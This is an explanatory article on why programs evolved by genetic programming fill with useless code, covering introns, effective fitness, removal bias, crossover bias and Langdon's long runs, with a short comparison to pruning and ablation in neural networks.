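# Useless and hidden structure in evolved programs, and what it suggests about trained neural networks

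## Genetic programming and the useless code it produces

Genetic programming breeds computer programs. A user supplies a task and a method for scoring attempts at it. The computer starts from random programs, copies the better ones with changes, and repeats this over many generations. Researchers developed the method in the 1980s, and the American computer scientist John Koza popularized it with a 1992 book. People have since used it to fit formulas to data, design circuits and control robots.

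Programs evolved by genetic programming tend to fill up with code that does nothing. For three decades researchers have asked why it accumulates, whether it helps the search, and how to separate it from the working code. Similar questions now come up about neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. They also come from an automatic process that scores behaviour and mostly ignores tidiness, and engineers who try to shrink or understand them find parts that seem to contribute nothing. How similar the two cases are depends on what the idle code in evolved programs is and how it gets there.

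### How the loop runs

Suppose we want a formula that turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 6 and 9. Genetic programming takes more steps to find one than a person, who would write 3x at once.

The user first lists the building blocks, say two inputs x and y, some constants, and the operations +, − and ×. The correct answer in this example doesn't depend on y, but programs can still use it. The computer then generates a population of random programs. This example uses four, though real populations usually have hundreds or thousands. The computer runs each program on every test case and adds up how far its answers are from the correct ones. That total is the program's fitness, and in this example lower is better.

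| Program | Output for x = 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 4 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 6 |
| (x + x) − 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 12 |

The next step is selection, most commonly by tournament, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them as a parent. Better programs therefore have more offspring, but weak ones can still be chosen. For example, (x + x) − 1 becomes a parent if the draw pairs it with a worse program, such as the constant 10.

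Crossover makes a new program by replacing a piece of one parent with a piece of another. For example, replacing the right-hand x in the parent x + x with the piece (x + x) from the parent (x + x) − 1 gives the child x + (x + x), which has an error of 0. Mutation randomly changes a single parent. Changing the plus sign in x + x to a minus, for instance, gives a program that always outputs 0 and has an error of 18. Random changes to a half-working program damage it like this far more often than they improve it. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the children, mutation about 1%, and copying the rest. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out.

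A program's length doesn't affect its score in this loop. The program x + (x + x) scores as well as 3 × x, and so would a program a thousand times longer with the same outputs. Crossover can easily make a child longer than either parent, because the piece it inserts can be longer than the piece it removes.

### Trees, register lists and graphs

The formulas above are trees, the oldest common form for programs in genetic programming. Each operation is a branching point with its arguments below it, and the value at the top, the root, is the output. Crossover swaps whole branches.

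Linear genetic programming uses a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order, much like machine code. Each instruction takes values from registers (numbered storage slots) and writes its result to a register. A linear program for the same task might look like this, with r0 holding the final answer:

```
r1 = x + x
r2 = x − y
r0 = r1 + x
```

No later instruction uses r2, so the middle line is idle.

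Cartesian genetic programming stores a program as a string of whole numbers that describes a grid of operations, much like a circuit diagram. For each position in the grid, one number specifies the operation and the others specify where its inputs come from. An operation is idle if no chain of connections runs from it to the output. The string usually has a fixed length, so the program cannot grow, but the share of the grid in use can rise and fall.

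*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) points out that the idle code in linear and Cartesian programs is mainly structural, meaning that it has no connection to the output. In a tree, every node connects to the root, so the idle code is mostly semantic, meaning that it is connected but the value it passes along doesn't affect the output.

### Two kinds of idle code in one tree

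The tree below also computes 3x. It has eleven nodes.

```
                +
           /         \
         +             ×
        / \           / \
       x   +         0   −
          / \           / \
         x   x         y   7

    x + (x + x)      0 × (y − 7)
    UNOPTIMISED      (y − 7) is INVIABLE
```

Researchers call code an intron if removing it from an evolved program doesn't change the program's output on the inputs tested. The drawing contains two kinds of intron, and changing one kind has a very different effect from changing the other.

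The piece (y − 7) is inviable code, an intron that cannot affect the output no matter how it is changed. Inviable code either never runs or, as here, produces a result that has no effect on the rest of the program. Replacing (y − 7) with a single constant or a branch with a million nodes would not change the output, because the result is still multiplied by zero. Genetic programming systems normally use safe versions of operations that can fail, such as division by zero, so even a strange replacement can slow the program down but not crash it.

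The piece x + (x + x) is unoptimised code. It runs and the program uses its result, but it has five nodes where 3 × x would need only three. Shortening it means rewriting it, since no node can simply be deleted, whereas in x + (y − y) the surplus could be deleted. Altering unoptimised code can change the output. If a mutation turns the lower plus sign into a multiplication, the piece becomes x + (x × x), the outputs for 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 6 and 12, and the error rises from 0 to 4. Some changes are harmless, such as replacing x + x with 2 × x, but a random change is unlikely to be.

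Both kinds can occur in the same branch. Deleting the whole right-hand side of the tree, including the multiplication, still leaves 3x, but only (y − 7) is inviable. The 0 is redundant, but changing it to 1 makes the program output 3x + y − 7.

Whether code is useless, or a mutation harmless, depends on the inputs used to test the program. Suppose the tree had (y − 2) where it now has 0, and y happened to equal 2 in every test case. The right-hand branch would still come to zero on every test, and no change to (y − 7) would affect the score. At y = 3, however, the branch would come to −4, and the program's output would be wrong by that amount. Similarly, if the only test cases were x = 0 and x = 2, the damaged piece x + (x × x) would give 0 and 6, exactly as 3x does, so the mutation would not change the fitness. At x = 5 it would give 30 instead of 15. Ordinary software also contains code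 that is needed but that some tests never run, such as a branch that handles 29 February when all the test data is from 2025.

The literal 0 in the drawing makes it easy to prove with algebra that (y − 7) has no effect on the output for any input. Such proofs are often infeasible for larger programs, especially those with loops. Researchers must then rely on a finite number of test runs, and code that has no effect in those runs might still change the output on inputs they didn't test.

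### How researchers noticed it, and what they called it

Genetic programming produced useless code from the start. Silva (2008) recounts in *Controlling Bloat* that most of the evolved programs in Koza's 1992 book contained pieces that could be removed without changing the results. Koza limited the depth of the program trees so that very large programs would not use up computer time, and he routinely edited the solutions at the end of each run to simplify expressions and remove redundant code.

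Two years later Peter Angeline, another early researcher in the field, named the redundant pieces introns. In biology an intron is a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before it builds a protein, and Silva calls the resemblance slight. Angeline described the pieces as extraneous and unnecessary but wanted to keep them. They gave crossover places to cut without changing what the program computed, and they appeared without anyone designing them in. In a 1994 chapter quoted by Silva, he wrote, "It is important then to not impede this emergent property", because it might be crucial to breeding good programs. In a note on the chapter for the field's bibliography, Angeline describes it as the first to take a positive view of introns, and remarks that colleagues showed they thought the extra code was bad by using the word "bloating".

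Banzhaf and Bakurov later also compared idle code in evolved programs to non-coding DNA, which carries no instructions for making proteins and by their figures makes up 97 to 99 per cent of the genome. Biologists first dismissed this DNA as junk, then found sequences in it that switch genes on and off. Banzhaf and Bakurov suspect that idle code might have a useful role as well. The comparison is a fair reason to look for one, but it is weak evidence for any particular answer. Regulatory DNA works because cells contain machinery that responds to it, and a program that evaluates arithmetic trees has no such machinery. Any benefit from idle code would therefore have to come through its effect on the offspring.

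The colleagues' word, bloat, became the usual term, and it now means growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Some growth is useful, since runs start from small random programs and a hard task may need a large one. But the computer has to store, run and swap the surplus code that bloat adds, and Silva's thesis reports that searches often stagnate as a result. William Langdon, who has studied the problem since the 1990s, jokingly called it the "survival of the fattest", according to the same thesis.

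*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) shows how far this growth can go. They bred trees for up to a million generations to match a polynomial of degree six, on a server that carried out as many as 139 billion program operations a second. Crossover produced programs of almost 400 million instructions, though six multiplications and six additions are enough to write such a polynomial, given the right constants. Langdon and Banzhaf deliberately left the run unbounded, whereas ordinary users cap program size or stop after a few dozen generations.

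Because some code has no effect on behaviour, Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish a program's genotype, the structure that mutation and crossover manipulate, from its phenotype, the structure that determines its output. In the tree above, the genotype is all eleven nodes, and the phenotype is the five-node piece x + (x + x), the effective code. Cutting away idle branches would not leave the shorter 3 × x, which is nowhere in the tree. Many genotypes share one phenotype, since any number of different branches could hang under that zero. On this account, bloat makes genotypes grow, while the phenotypes inside them can stay much smaller. Banzhaf and Bakurov extract the phenotypes with a simplification algorithm and argue that anyone who wants to understand an evolved solution needs to look only at its phenotype.

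Researchers disagree about why genotypes grow like this. Silva sets out six main theories, some of which overlap. Angeline's idea that introns shield a program from crossover became one of the most influential. *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) presented evidence against intron-based explanations of tree growth in general.

### What a neural network is, for comparison

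A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It is built from units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights determine what the network computes, much as the choice of nodes determines what a tree computes.

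Training adjusts a neural network's weights, usually by gradient descent. The smallest network has one weight, w, and outputs w × x. Suppose w starts at 1 and the correct output is 6 when x is 2. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w, which is −16, so a larger w would reduce the error. Gradient descent moves w a small step in that direction. If the step is 0.05 times the size of the slope, w becomes 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3. In a large network, the computer calculates the slope for every weight, often billions of them, and adjusts them all together. Reinforcement learning scores a network's behaviour with a reward instead of comparing it with a correct answer, but modern systems normally still use gradient steps to adjust the weights. Genetic programming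 has no slope to follow, so it makes random changes and then tests their effects.

Researchers study trained networks partly by ablation, which means switching off a part, such as a unit or a layer, and measuring how performance changes. Pruning permanently removes weights, units or layers, usually so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run. In both cases, whether a part appears useless depends on the test inputs, as it does with introns. Switching off a unit may have no effect on a thousand test questions but still change the answer to another.

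A trained neural network cannot bloat in the sense that an evolved tree does, because engineers normally fix the number of layers and weights before training, and gradient descent changes the values of the weights without adding any. The network is more like a Cartesian program with its fixed grid, and any likeness to bloat lies in how training uses the capacity the network already has.

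## Protection from destructive crossover and mutation

Crossover usually breaks something when it inserts code into a working part of a program, but when it inserts code into an idle part, the child often behaves exactly as its parent did. A program with idle code should therefore have more undamaged offspring than a program with the same behaviour and no idle code, and the offspring inherit the idle code. This is the protection theory of bloat, which is close to Angeline's view of introns.

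### Effective fitness

Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, turned the idea into a formula in 1995. In their model a higher fitness is better, and selection alone would give each program copies in proportion to its fitness. Crossover then alters some of the copies, some of the alterations hit working code, and most of those hits do damage. Subtracting the damaged copies leaves the program's effective fitness, which determines how common it will be in the next generation:

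```
effective fitness = f × (1 − c × d × E / T)
```

Here f is the program's fitness, c is the share of copies that undergo crossover, and d is the chance that a crossover in working code makes the child worse. E is the effective length, the number of instructions that affect the output, and T is the total length. The fraction E / T stands for the chance that crossover lands in working code.

Suppose that four programs behave identically and have 20 effective instructions each, but carry different amounts of idle code. With a crossover rate of 0.9 and a 0.75 chance of damage, the formula gives these values:

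| Total instructions | Chance that a crossover hits working code | Copies lost to damage | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 67.5% | 0.33 × f |
| 40 | 50% | 33.8% | 0.66 × f |
| 200 | 10% | 6.8% | 0.93 × f |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.99 × f |

The 200-instruction program has about 41% more undamaged copies per generation than the 40-instruction program. If nothing else changed, the ratio of its copies to the shorter program's would grow about thirtyfold in ten generations. Further padding helps less, with an increase from 200 to 2,000 instructions adding under 7%. But the gain never falls to zero, so the formula implies no length at which growth should stop.

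Effective fitness also rises when the working code gets shorter, even if the program loses some fitness. For example, a program with a fitness of 10 and 20 effective instructions out of 40 has an effective fitness of 6.6. If it loses ten effective instructions and a tenth of its fitness, it has 10 effective instructions out of 30, and its effective fitness rises to 9 × 0.775, or about 7.0. The shorter program will therefore spread faster than the original, despite its lower fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf call this a compression pressure. They argue that it favours short solutions, which tend to work on new inputs as well, but that it can also make a search converge on a short, incomplete solution when a longer one would have been right.

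The same arithmetic means that a program can gain from reusing code. If a block of ten instructions occurs three times, moving it into a subroutine removes two copies of the block but adds three calls and the overhead of the definition. Nordin and Banzhaf suggest that this is one reason subroutines appear spontaneously in evolved programs when the system allows them, and why they don't appear on simple problems, where there is little to save.

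The formula assumes that crossover can land in idle code without doing harm. This is true of inviable code. A cut in unoptimised code usually changes the output, so that code counts as part of the target.

### Evidence from linear programs

Nordin and Banzhaf tested their account on a population of 2,000 linear programs, which had to reproduce a polynomial with large constants from ten input-output pairs. To measure effective length, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counted it as an intron if the program still gave the same ten outputs. Until about generation 7, the errors fell quickly and the lengths changed little. Then the effective length shrank, after which the total length began to grow exponentially while the effective length stayed small and the average error kept falling. In longer runs, the growth never levelled off.

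Early in the run, crossover most often produced a much worse child, with more than double its parent's error, and the next most common result was no change at all. From about generation 15, damaging crossovers became rarer as idle code made up more of each program. Idle code in a linear program gives only partial protection, since a newly inserted instruction can overwrite a register that matters. But swapping one idle stretch for another does no harm, so the protection improves when the rest of the population is also full of idle code. That may be part of why the growth of idle code accelerates.

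The replacement test misses pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as a = a + 1 followed by a = a − 1, because removing either one alone changes the output. Crossover can separate such a pair and break the program, so pairs offer poor protection. In the same experiments, Nordin and Banzhaf found a small proportion of these pairs in the first generations, but single idle instructions soon replaced them. This change is perhaps better evidence for protection than growth is, because every theory of bloat has to explain growth, while protection also explains why sturdy introns should displace fragile ones.

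The formula applies to any operator that tends to do damage, not just crossover, and the idle code that spreads should be the kind that resists that operator. In Nordin's machine-code system, runs with a lot of crossover typically produced idle instructions such as r1 = r1 + 0, which a mutation can easily turn into working code. When the mutation rate went up, instructions of the form r1 = r2 >> r3 became common instead. Here >> shifts a number's binary digits to the right, which divides it by a power of two. Changing the registers in such an instruction is less likely to affect the program's fitness.

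Idle code and protection rise together in these runs, but this doesn't show whether one causes the other. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996) intervened by adding idle material themselves. An explicitly defined intron is a value placed between two instructions. It computes nothing, but it changes how likely crossover is to cut at that point, and it can evolve along with the program. Adding these values could improve fitness and performance on new data and reduce computing time. They also partly replaced the introns that arise naturally, as expected if both serve the same function.

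Nordin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection that idle code can provide. Idle stretches between useful blocks make crossover more likely to exchange whole blocks than to split them, which could help the search. Idle code can also shield the entire program, so that nearly every child behaves like its parent and the search makes little progress. Which effect dominates may depend on how easily the idle code can grow. In the linear experiments, the search quickly got stuck on mediocre solutions when the artificial introns could expand too freely.

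Artificial introns mostly did worse in trees, where Silva reports that they usually degraded the search, though Angeline obtained good results in 1996 with a scheme that let the values change only gradually. Neither outcome settles why natural introns spread. Introns can spread because they protect offspring and still hinder the search, since they also block the rare crossovers that would have improved a program. The finding that helps explain bloat comes from linear programs, where artificial introns partly replaced natural ones.

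### Changing how mutation depends on length

If idle code spreads because it draws damage away from working code, it should lose its advantage when the risk to the working code no longer depends on the program's length. *The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) tested this in a simulated ecosystem. Agents forage on a grid of renewing resources, and each runs a linear program of up to 27 instructions, chosen from six: look up, look down, look left, look right, move, and reproduce. The simulation has no separate fitness score, so programs spread if their agents survive and reproduce. There is no crossover, and offspring are clones except that a mutation sometimes changes, adds or deletes an instruction.

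Agents could execute only a few instructions per turn, so in most versions of the simulation useless instructions wasted time needed for foraging, and agents with bloated programs were outcompeted. But when reproduction used no resources and always succeeded if there was room, the successful agents reproduced and died within their first turn. If agents could execute two instructions per turn, any instruction after the second never ran, so extra length didn't waste time or affect behaviour.

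In the run that Stevenson presents, the two-instruction program "reproduce, move" dominated at first. After 20,000 generations, longer and longer versions appeared and replaced it, although they executed the same instructions. Each child had a 1 in 30 chance of a single mutation at a random place in its program. Any mutation in a two-instruction program hits working code, but in a program of 27 instructions, only about 7% of mutations hit the two that matter.

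Stevenson then repeated the run, but gave each instruction its own separate chance of mutating. A long tail of idle instructions now added mutations without reducing the number that hit the two working instructions, so longer programs no longer had an advantage. Programs could still grow, since mutations could add instructions as before.

This is the cleanest test of protection among these experiments, because it changes the risk without changing how the programs behave. But Stevenson shows only one representative run, in a tiny language, with agents that live for a single turn. The result shows that protection from mutation can be enough to make longer programs win, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary run it causes.

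### Less destructive crossover in trees

Tackett, another early researcher, rejected the protection theory in favour of hitchhiking. Selection acts on whole programs, so useless code can spread because it sits next to useful code. Silva reports that Tackett supported this view with evidence that programs grew faster when selection was stronger and did not grow at all when parents were chosen at random.

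Those findings fit the hitchhiking and protection explanations equally well. With random selection, a damaged child is as likely to become a parent as an undamaged one, so avoiding damage brings no advantage. Lee Altenberg suggested that crossover alone causes growth, because very small programs have more room to gain code than to lose it. The findings do count against this idea, since growth of that kind shouldn't need selection.

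Tackett's other experiment is a more serious problem for the protection explanation. It used brood recombination, in which each pair of parents produces many children and only the best survive. This makes crossover less destructive, but programs grew as much as before. In the earlier example, a single crossover damages the program of 40 instructions with a probability of 0.375 and the program of 200 with a probability of 0.075. If each has four children and keeps the best, the chance that at least one is undamaged is about 98% for the shorter program and over 99.9% for the longer one. This would reduce the advantage of padding from 41% to about 2%, which should make growth far slower, so something other than protection was probably making those trees grow.

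Terence Soule and James Foster got the opposite result with a stricter rule. In their experiments, a child entered the next generation only if it was better than its parents, and otherwise a parent took its place. Trees grew much less than with standard crossover. The protection hypothesis predicts this, because a parent replaces any damaged child and padding therefore gives no advantage. Without destructive crossover, the effective code was also significantly longer in virtually every generation, as expected if damage from crossover compresses working code.

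Luke objected that the strict rule might only delay growth. Since most children fail the test, each generation consists largely of copies from the one before. If one child in twenty passed, for example, fifty generations would produce only as many new programs as two or three ordinary generations. The trees might be small at the end only because they had gone through few changes.

Silva mentions two pieces of evidence against Luke's objection. First, average fitness rose faster under the strict rule than with standard crossover, which suggests that evolution had not stalled. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because discarding every worse child raises the average almost automatically, even when few changes are accepted. Second, Soule and Robert Heckendorn used mutations of single nodes and found signs that code grows in response to destructive operators. That supports the protection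 theory without relying on a rule that fills the population with copied parents. Neither finding measures tree growth per accepted change, which would answer the objection directly.

### Removal bias

Soule also tried a more lenient rule that accepted children at least as good as their parents. Damaged children still do no harm under this rule, so protection should be worthless and growth should stop. Trees grew substantially anyway, though less than with standard crossover. In a doctoral dissertation that used three test problems from very different fields, Soule concluded that protection is a definite cause of growth but can't explain all of it, and proposed removal bias to account for the rest.

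Removal bias arises because taking out a large branch is riskier than putting one in. If crossover lands in the inviable piece (y − 7) of the earlier tree for x + (x + x) + 0 × (y − 7), it can remove the whole piece (three nodes) or just the y or the 7. If all three places are equally likely, it removes 1.7 nodes on average. To remove more, it would have to cut higher in the tree and take out something that matters. The incoming branch has no such limit, because anything under the multiplication by zero is harmless. If incoming branches average five nodes, the children that keep their parent's behaviour will be 3.3 nodes larger on average.

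Selection creates this surplus by discarding the children that lost something important, because those children tend to have lost large branches. Soule and Heckendorn found in 2002 that damage from crossover increased with the size of the removed branch but hardly depended on the size of the inserted one. Crossover alone doesn't create the surplus, since every branch that one parent loses goes to the other.

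Both causes need inviable code and selection against damaged children. Protection means that the padding a program already has gives it more surviving offspring, whereas removal bias makes the surviving offspring larger than their parents even if padding doesn't increase their number. The lenient rule therefore stops protection but not removal bias. The strict rule stops both, because a child that only matches its parent can't enter the population. Soule's tests showed that removal bias occurs and is large enough to explain the growth that protection doesn't. It could also explain why Tackett's trees kept growing, since the best child in a brood will often be one made by removing only a small idle branch from its parent.

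The strict rule accepts even fewer children than the lenient one, so Luke could again attribute the lack of growth to copied parents. The measurements of branch size are better evidence for removal bias because they don't depend on either rule.

### Barring crossover from inviable code

In 2000 Luke tested the intron theories in trees with a procedure called marking, which identifies the inviable parts of each tree and prevents crossover from cutting inside them. This removes the protection that inviable code provides, because every cut is then made in code that can affect the output, however much inviable code the tree has. In the earlier example, the program with 180 idle instructions out of 200 would keep 0.33 of its fitness instead of 0.93, the same as a program with no idle instructions. Marking also removes the conditions for removal bias, at least in its original form, because crossover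 can no longer insert large branches where they have no effect.

According to Silva, inviable code declined significantly, but the trees grew even more than before, and the growth now came from unoptimised code. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which trees grow because idle code absorbs damage, since unoptimised code offers little protection. Silva adds that the tree experiments supporting the protection theory had counted only inviable code, so they could not have revealed growth in unoptimised code.

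The extra growth doesn't show that inviable code had been holding growth back. Marking also makes crossover more destructive by removing the harmless places to cut, and that could itself change how trees grow. But if protection by inviable code were the general cause of bloat, removing that protection should have sharply reduced growth, and it didn't. Luke instead links growth to the depth of the cut, since changes far from the root of a tree tend to do less harm.

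The decline in inviable code when it could no longer absorb crossovers still supports protection, though removal bias would also predict it. The case is stronger in linear programs, where most idle code has no connection to the output and where Stevenson could remove the advantage of length by changing only the mutation rule. Even there, protection may not be the main source of growth. Silva cites later work in which Markus Brameier and Banzhaf attributed most of the growth in linear programs to crossovers that leave fitness unchanged, rather than to destructive ones. Protection is thus a well-supported reason for inviable code to spread, but trees can bloat without it.

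## Growth that needs no protective role

Several theories explain how programs can grow even when idle code doesn't benefit them. One is based on the number of long programs that exist, another on how deep in a tree a change occurs, and a third on the sizes of the programs that crossover produces.

### More long programs than short ones

Better programs are easy to find at the start of a run, but improvements soon become rare. From then on, most of the children that selection keeps are only as good as their parents. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argued that this is enough to make programs grow. Any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones, so children that perform as well as their parents will tend to be longer.

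There are far more large programs than small ones. If every operation takes two arguments, a tree with 5 operations has 11 nodes and 42 possible shapes, while a tree with 10 operations has 21 nodes and 16,796 possible shapes, about 400 times as many. Each shape also allows many different programs, depending on which operations and inputs fill its nodes. With three operations (+, − and ×) and two inputs (x and y), there are 653,184 programs of 11 nodes and about 2 trillion of 21 nodes.

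Most of those programs compute something else, so the argument depends on the assumption that, above some length, the share of programs with a given behaviour stays roughly constant. If one program in a thousand computed 3x at both sizes, about 650 programs with 11 nodes would compute it, and about 2 billion with 21 nodes.

A 2004 tutorial by Langdon includes a tiny machine that shows how such a share can settle. The machine has a single one-bit register, which starts out holding the input. Its four instructions set the register to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. Counting every possible program gives these totals:

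| Instructions in the program | Possible programs | Always output 0 | Output depends on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 496 (48%) | 32 (3%) |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 523,776 (50%) | 1,024 (0.1%) |

The share of programs that always output 0 levels off at half, while their number roughly quadruples with each added instruction. But the share of programs that use the input shrinks toward zero. Langdon showed that in most linear systems whose instructions can overwrite the input, almost all very long programs likewise output a constant. The assumption is safer when programs cannot overwrite their inputs, as in trees.

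Among longer programs, the share that are solutions changes fairly little with length in the task that Langdon and Poli used, where a simulated ant has to find 89 pieces of food along a broken trail on a 32 by 32 grid. By Langdon's figures, random search needs to try about 2.7 million programs of length 50 to find a solution, or 4.7 million of length 500, so the share falls by less than half while the length increases tenfold. Solutions are more common among shorter programs, and at length 18, 400,000 tries are enough.

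Crossover modifies programs already in the population rather than sampling evenly from all possible programs, so these counts aren't enough to predict how the population will change. On average, crossover inserts as much code as it removes, so long programs can take over only if they have more surviving offspring than short ones. The other two theories each give a reason why long programs would.

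### Deeper changes do less harm

Luke's theory, as Silva describes it, rests on the observation that changes deep in a tree tend to affect fitness less than changes near the root. Langdon (2017) argues in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* that this happens because an operation's output can contain less information than its inputs, but never more. If a change flips a true-or-false value in all 64 test cases, and each operation above it hides the change in half of the cases that still differ, the change affects 32 cases after one operation, 8 after three and 1 after six. After ten, it will usually have no effect.

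Larger trees have deeper places to cut. Evolved trees are close in depth to random binary trees, which have about √(2πs) levels for s nodes, or about 79 levels for 1,000 nodes and 790 for 100,000. Random crossover points therefore tend to be deeper in larger trees, where crossover is more likely to be harmless and more offspring survive. A deep cut also removes only a small branch, so removal bias can arise even in trees with no inviable code.

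As in the protection theory, large programs in this account lose fewer offspring to damage. But the program can run the extra code and use its results, as long as the operations above that code weaken the effect of changes to it. This fits Luke's marking experiment, in which the growth came from unoptimised code. Luke concludes that large size allows inviable code to spread, rather than inviable code causing the growth.

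### Crossover makes many small programs

Riccardo Poli, Stephen Dignum and their colleagues proposed the most recent theory in Silva's survey, known as crossover bias. When two trees exchange branches, one gains exactly what the other loses, so their average size stays the same. But the sizes spread out. Suppose that eight trees of 11 nodes each form four pairs and swap branches as follows:

| Pair | Branches exchanged | Sizes of the two children |
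|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 node for 1 node | 11 and 11 |
| 2 | 5 nodes for 3 nodes | 9 and 13 |
| 3 | 9 nodes for 1 node | 3 and 19 |
| 4 | the whole tree for 1 node | 1 and 21 |

The children still average 11 nodes. Suppose the task needs at least five nodes and the six larger children all do it equally well. Selection removes the trees of 1 and 3 nodes, and the other six average 14. The average rose even though the tree of 21 nodes had no advantage over the tree of 9 and no idle code protected anything. The next round of crossover will keep the average at 14 but make more tiny trees, and removing those will raise the average again.

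A theorem that George Price published in 1970 gives the same result. For operators that leave the average size unchanged, it says:

```
change in mean size = covariance(size, offspring) / mean offspring
```

The covariance is positive when larger programs tend to have more offspring. If the next generation also has eight programs, each of the six survivors has 4/3 offspring on average, and the two tiny trees have none. The covariance is then 3 and the mean number of offspring is 1, so the mean size rises by 3, from 11 to 14.

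Repeated crossover without selection produces many small trees and a few very large ones. Silva reports that populations that start with this distribution of sizes bloat more easily than those created in the usual ways. As the theory predicts, the effect is also stronger when the average tree is small, because more of the children are then too small to do the task. In Langdon's long runs, the theory predicted the range of tree sizes and the most common size reasonably well. But groups of trees were more alike in size than random crossover would make them, which suggests that even weak selection continued to shape the distribution.

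### Growth stops when selection is random

Later experiments confirmed Tackett's finding that programs don't grow when the computer chooses parents at random. Langdon and Poli compared runs of the ant problem with and without selection and concluded that selection causes the growth. They repeated the comparison without crossover in *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998) and reached the same conclusion.

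Price's theorem explains why. If parents are chosen at random in the earlier example, the trees of 1 and 3 nodes have as many offspring on average as the others. The expected covariance is then zero, so the mean should stay near 11, though it can still move by chance. Langdon found that without selection the average size wanders up and down, and that a population can get stuck if all its trees become tiny, because crossover cannot build large trees out of single nodes.

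This control can't show which of the main theories is right because, as Silva points out, they all depend on selection. The runs with mutation alone are more informative, since growth without crossover means crossover bias can't be the only cause.

Selection also keeps trees growing after fitness can no longer improve. In Langdon's 2017 runs, explosive growth continued after a perfect program had appeared. This conflicts with a claim by Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein, cited by Silva, that programs tend to grow until they fit the data perfectly.

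### Harmless changes in linear programs

Idle code makes neutral changes (those that leave fitness the same) more common, so a link between the two could run in either direction. Brameier and Banzhaf (2003), in *Neutral Variations Cause Bloat in Linear GP*, tested this with mutations that altered programs in the smallest possible steps. They found that neutral changes directly cause idle code to appear and grow, while changes that altered fitness had considerably less influence. Silva describes the changes as crossovers, but this system relied on mutation.

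For example, if a program has four registers and all ten of its instructions are effective, deleting an instruction will usually change the output. But inserting one does no harm if it writes to a register that no longer matters. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, calculate that three quarters of possible instructions are harmless to insert where only one of the four registers still matters, and half where two do. Most harmless mutations will therefore add an instruction, even if the computer tries deletions just as often. The imbalance shrinks as idle code builds up, because idle instructions are safe to delete. Once 60% of the program is idle, 60% of deletions are harmless, so this effect alone would not make a program grow forever.

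Huang and colleagues also give a more general argument. They sort all possible linear programs by length and measure each one's distance from the nearest optimal program as the number of instructions to add or remove. They conclude that, from a given distance, adding instructions is more likely than removing them to leave a program at least as close to an optimum. This relies on the share of programs at each distance staying similar as length changes, and Langdon and Poli's argument relies on a similar assumption. In 50 runs on each of several formula-fitting problems, programs grew steadily even though additions and deletions were equally likely.

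Among randomly generated programs, the average error rose with length. Evolution can thus favour adding an instruction to a particular program even though longer programs are worse on average.

The same analysis estimates the minimum number of generations needed to reach an optimal program. For a problem whose shortest solution has 11 instructions, this minimum was lower for programs of up to about 20 instructions than for longer ones. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping programs as small as the task allows. But the estimate is a best case, and the accompanying experiments varied how many instructions each mutation changed, not program length.

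### Runs of up to a million generations

Langdon used the shapes of random trees to predict how fast programs should grow. In his experiments, trees gained very roughly one level per generation. If evolved trees are about as deep as random trees of the same size, a tree of d levels has about d²/2π nodes, or about 1,600 at 100 levels and 6,400 at 200. Size should therefore grow at most with the square of the number of generations.

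Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000) tested the prediction of quadratic growth in runs of up to 600 generations. Growth reached the quadratic rate on a formula-fitting problem but was slower on a true-or-false problem, where nearly all the trees came to have the same fitness.

The 2017 study followed a true-or-false problem, the 6-multiplexer, for much longer. Two of the six inputs select which of the other four the program should output. Fitness is the number of correct answers across all 64 input combinations. The main runs used 500 trees, crossover without mutation, and tournaments of seven.

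In a typical run, all 500 trees first had perfect scores in generation 312. After that, a third of the generations contained only perfect trees, and another 28% contained one imperfect tree. Breeding a generation takes 1,000 tournaments, and a single imperfect tree takes part in only about 14 of them. In the others, all the trees have equal scores, so the winner is picked at random. But the imperfect trees tended to be small, and removing them was enough to keep the average size rising over thousands of generations.

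Large trees rarely had worse offspring, because their working code was a small core around the root. In generation 500, one tree had 16,831 nodes, of which only 141 were effective. The core was surrounded by operations that gave the same output in every test case, such as an input ANDed with its own negation, which always gives 0. Changes beneath such an operation usually didn't affect its output. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only in this ineffective code.

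Langdon used the size of the core to estimate where growth should stop. A random cut hits a core of C nodes in a tree of S nodes with probability C/S. A population of P trees therefore has about P × C/S hits per generation, which is less than one when S is greater than P × C. With 500 trees and an average core of 497 nodes, the balancing point is 248,500 nodes. Above it, most generations contain no damaged trees for selection to remove, so the average size drifts. If the trees shrink far enough, crossover starts to damage them again and growth resumes.

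To test the estimate, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 trees for up to 100,000 generations without a size limit. The expected balancing point was about 25,000 nodes and the median average size was 42,507, so the formula gives a rough centre for the fluctuations in size. Trees could still grow far larger. The largest in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of the run's maximum.

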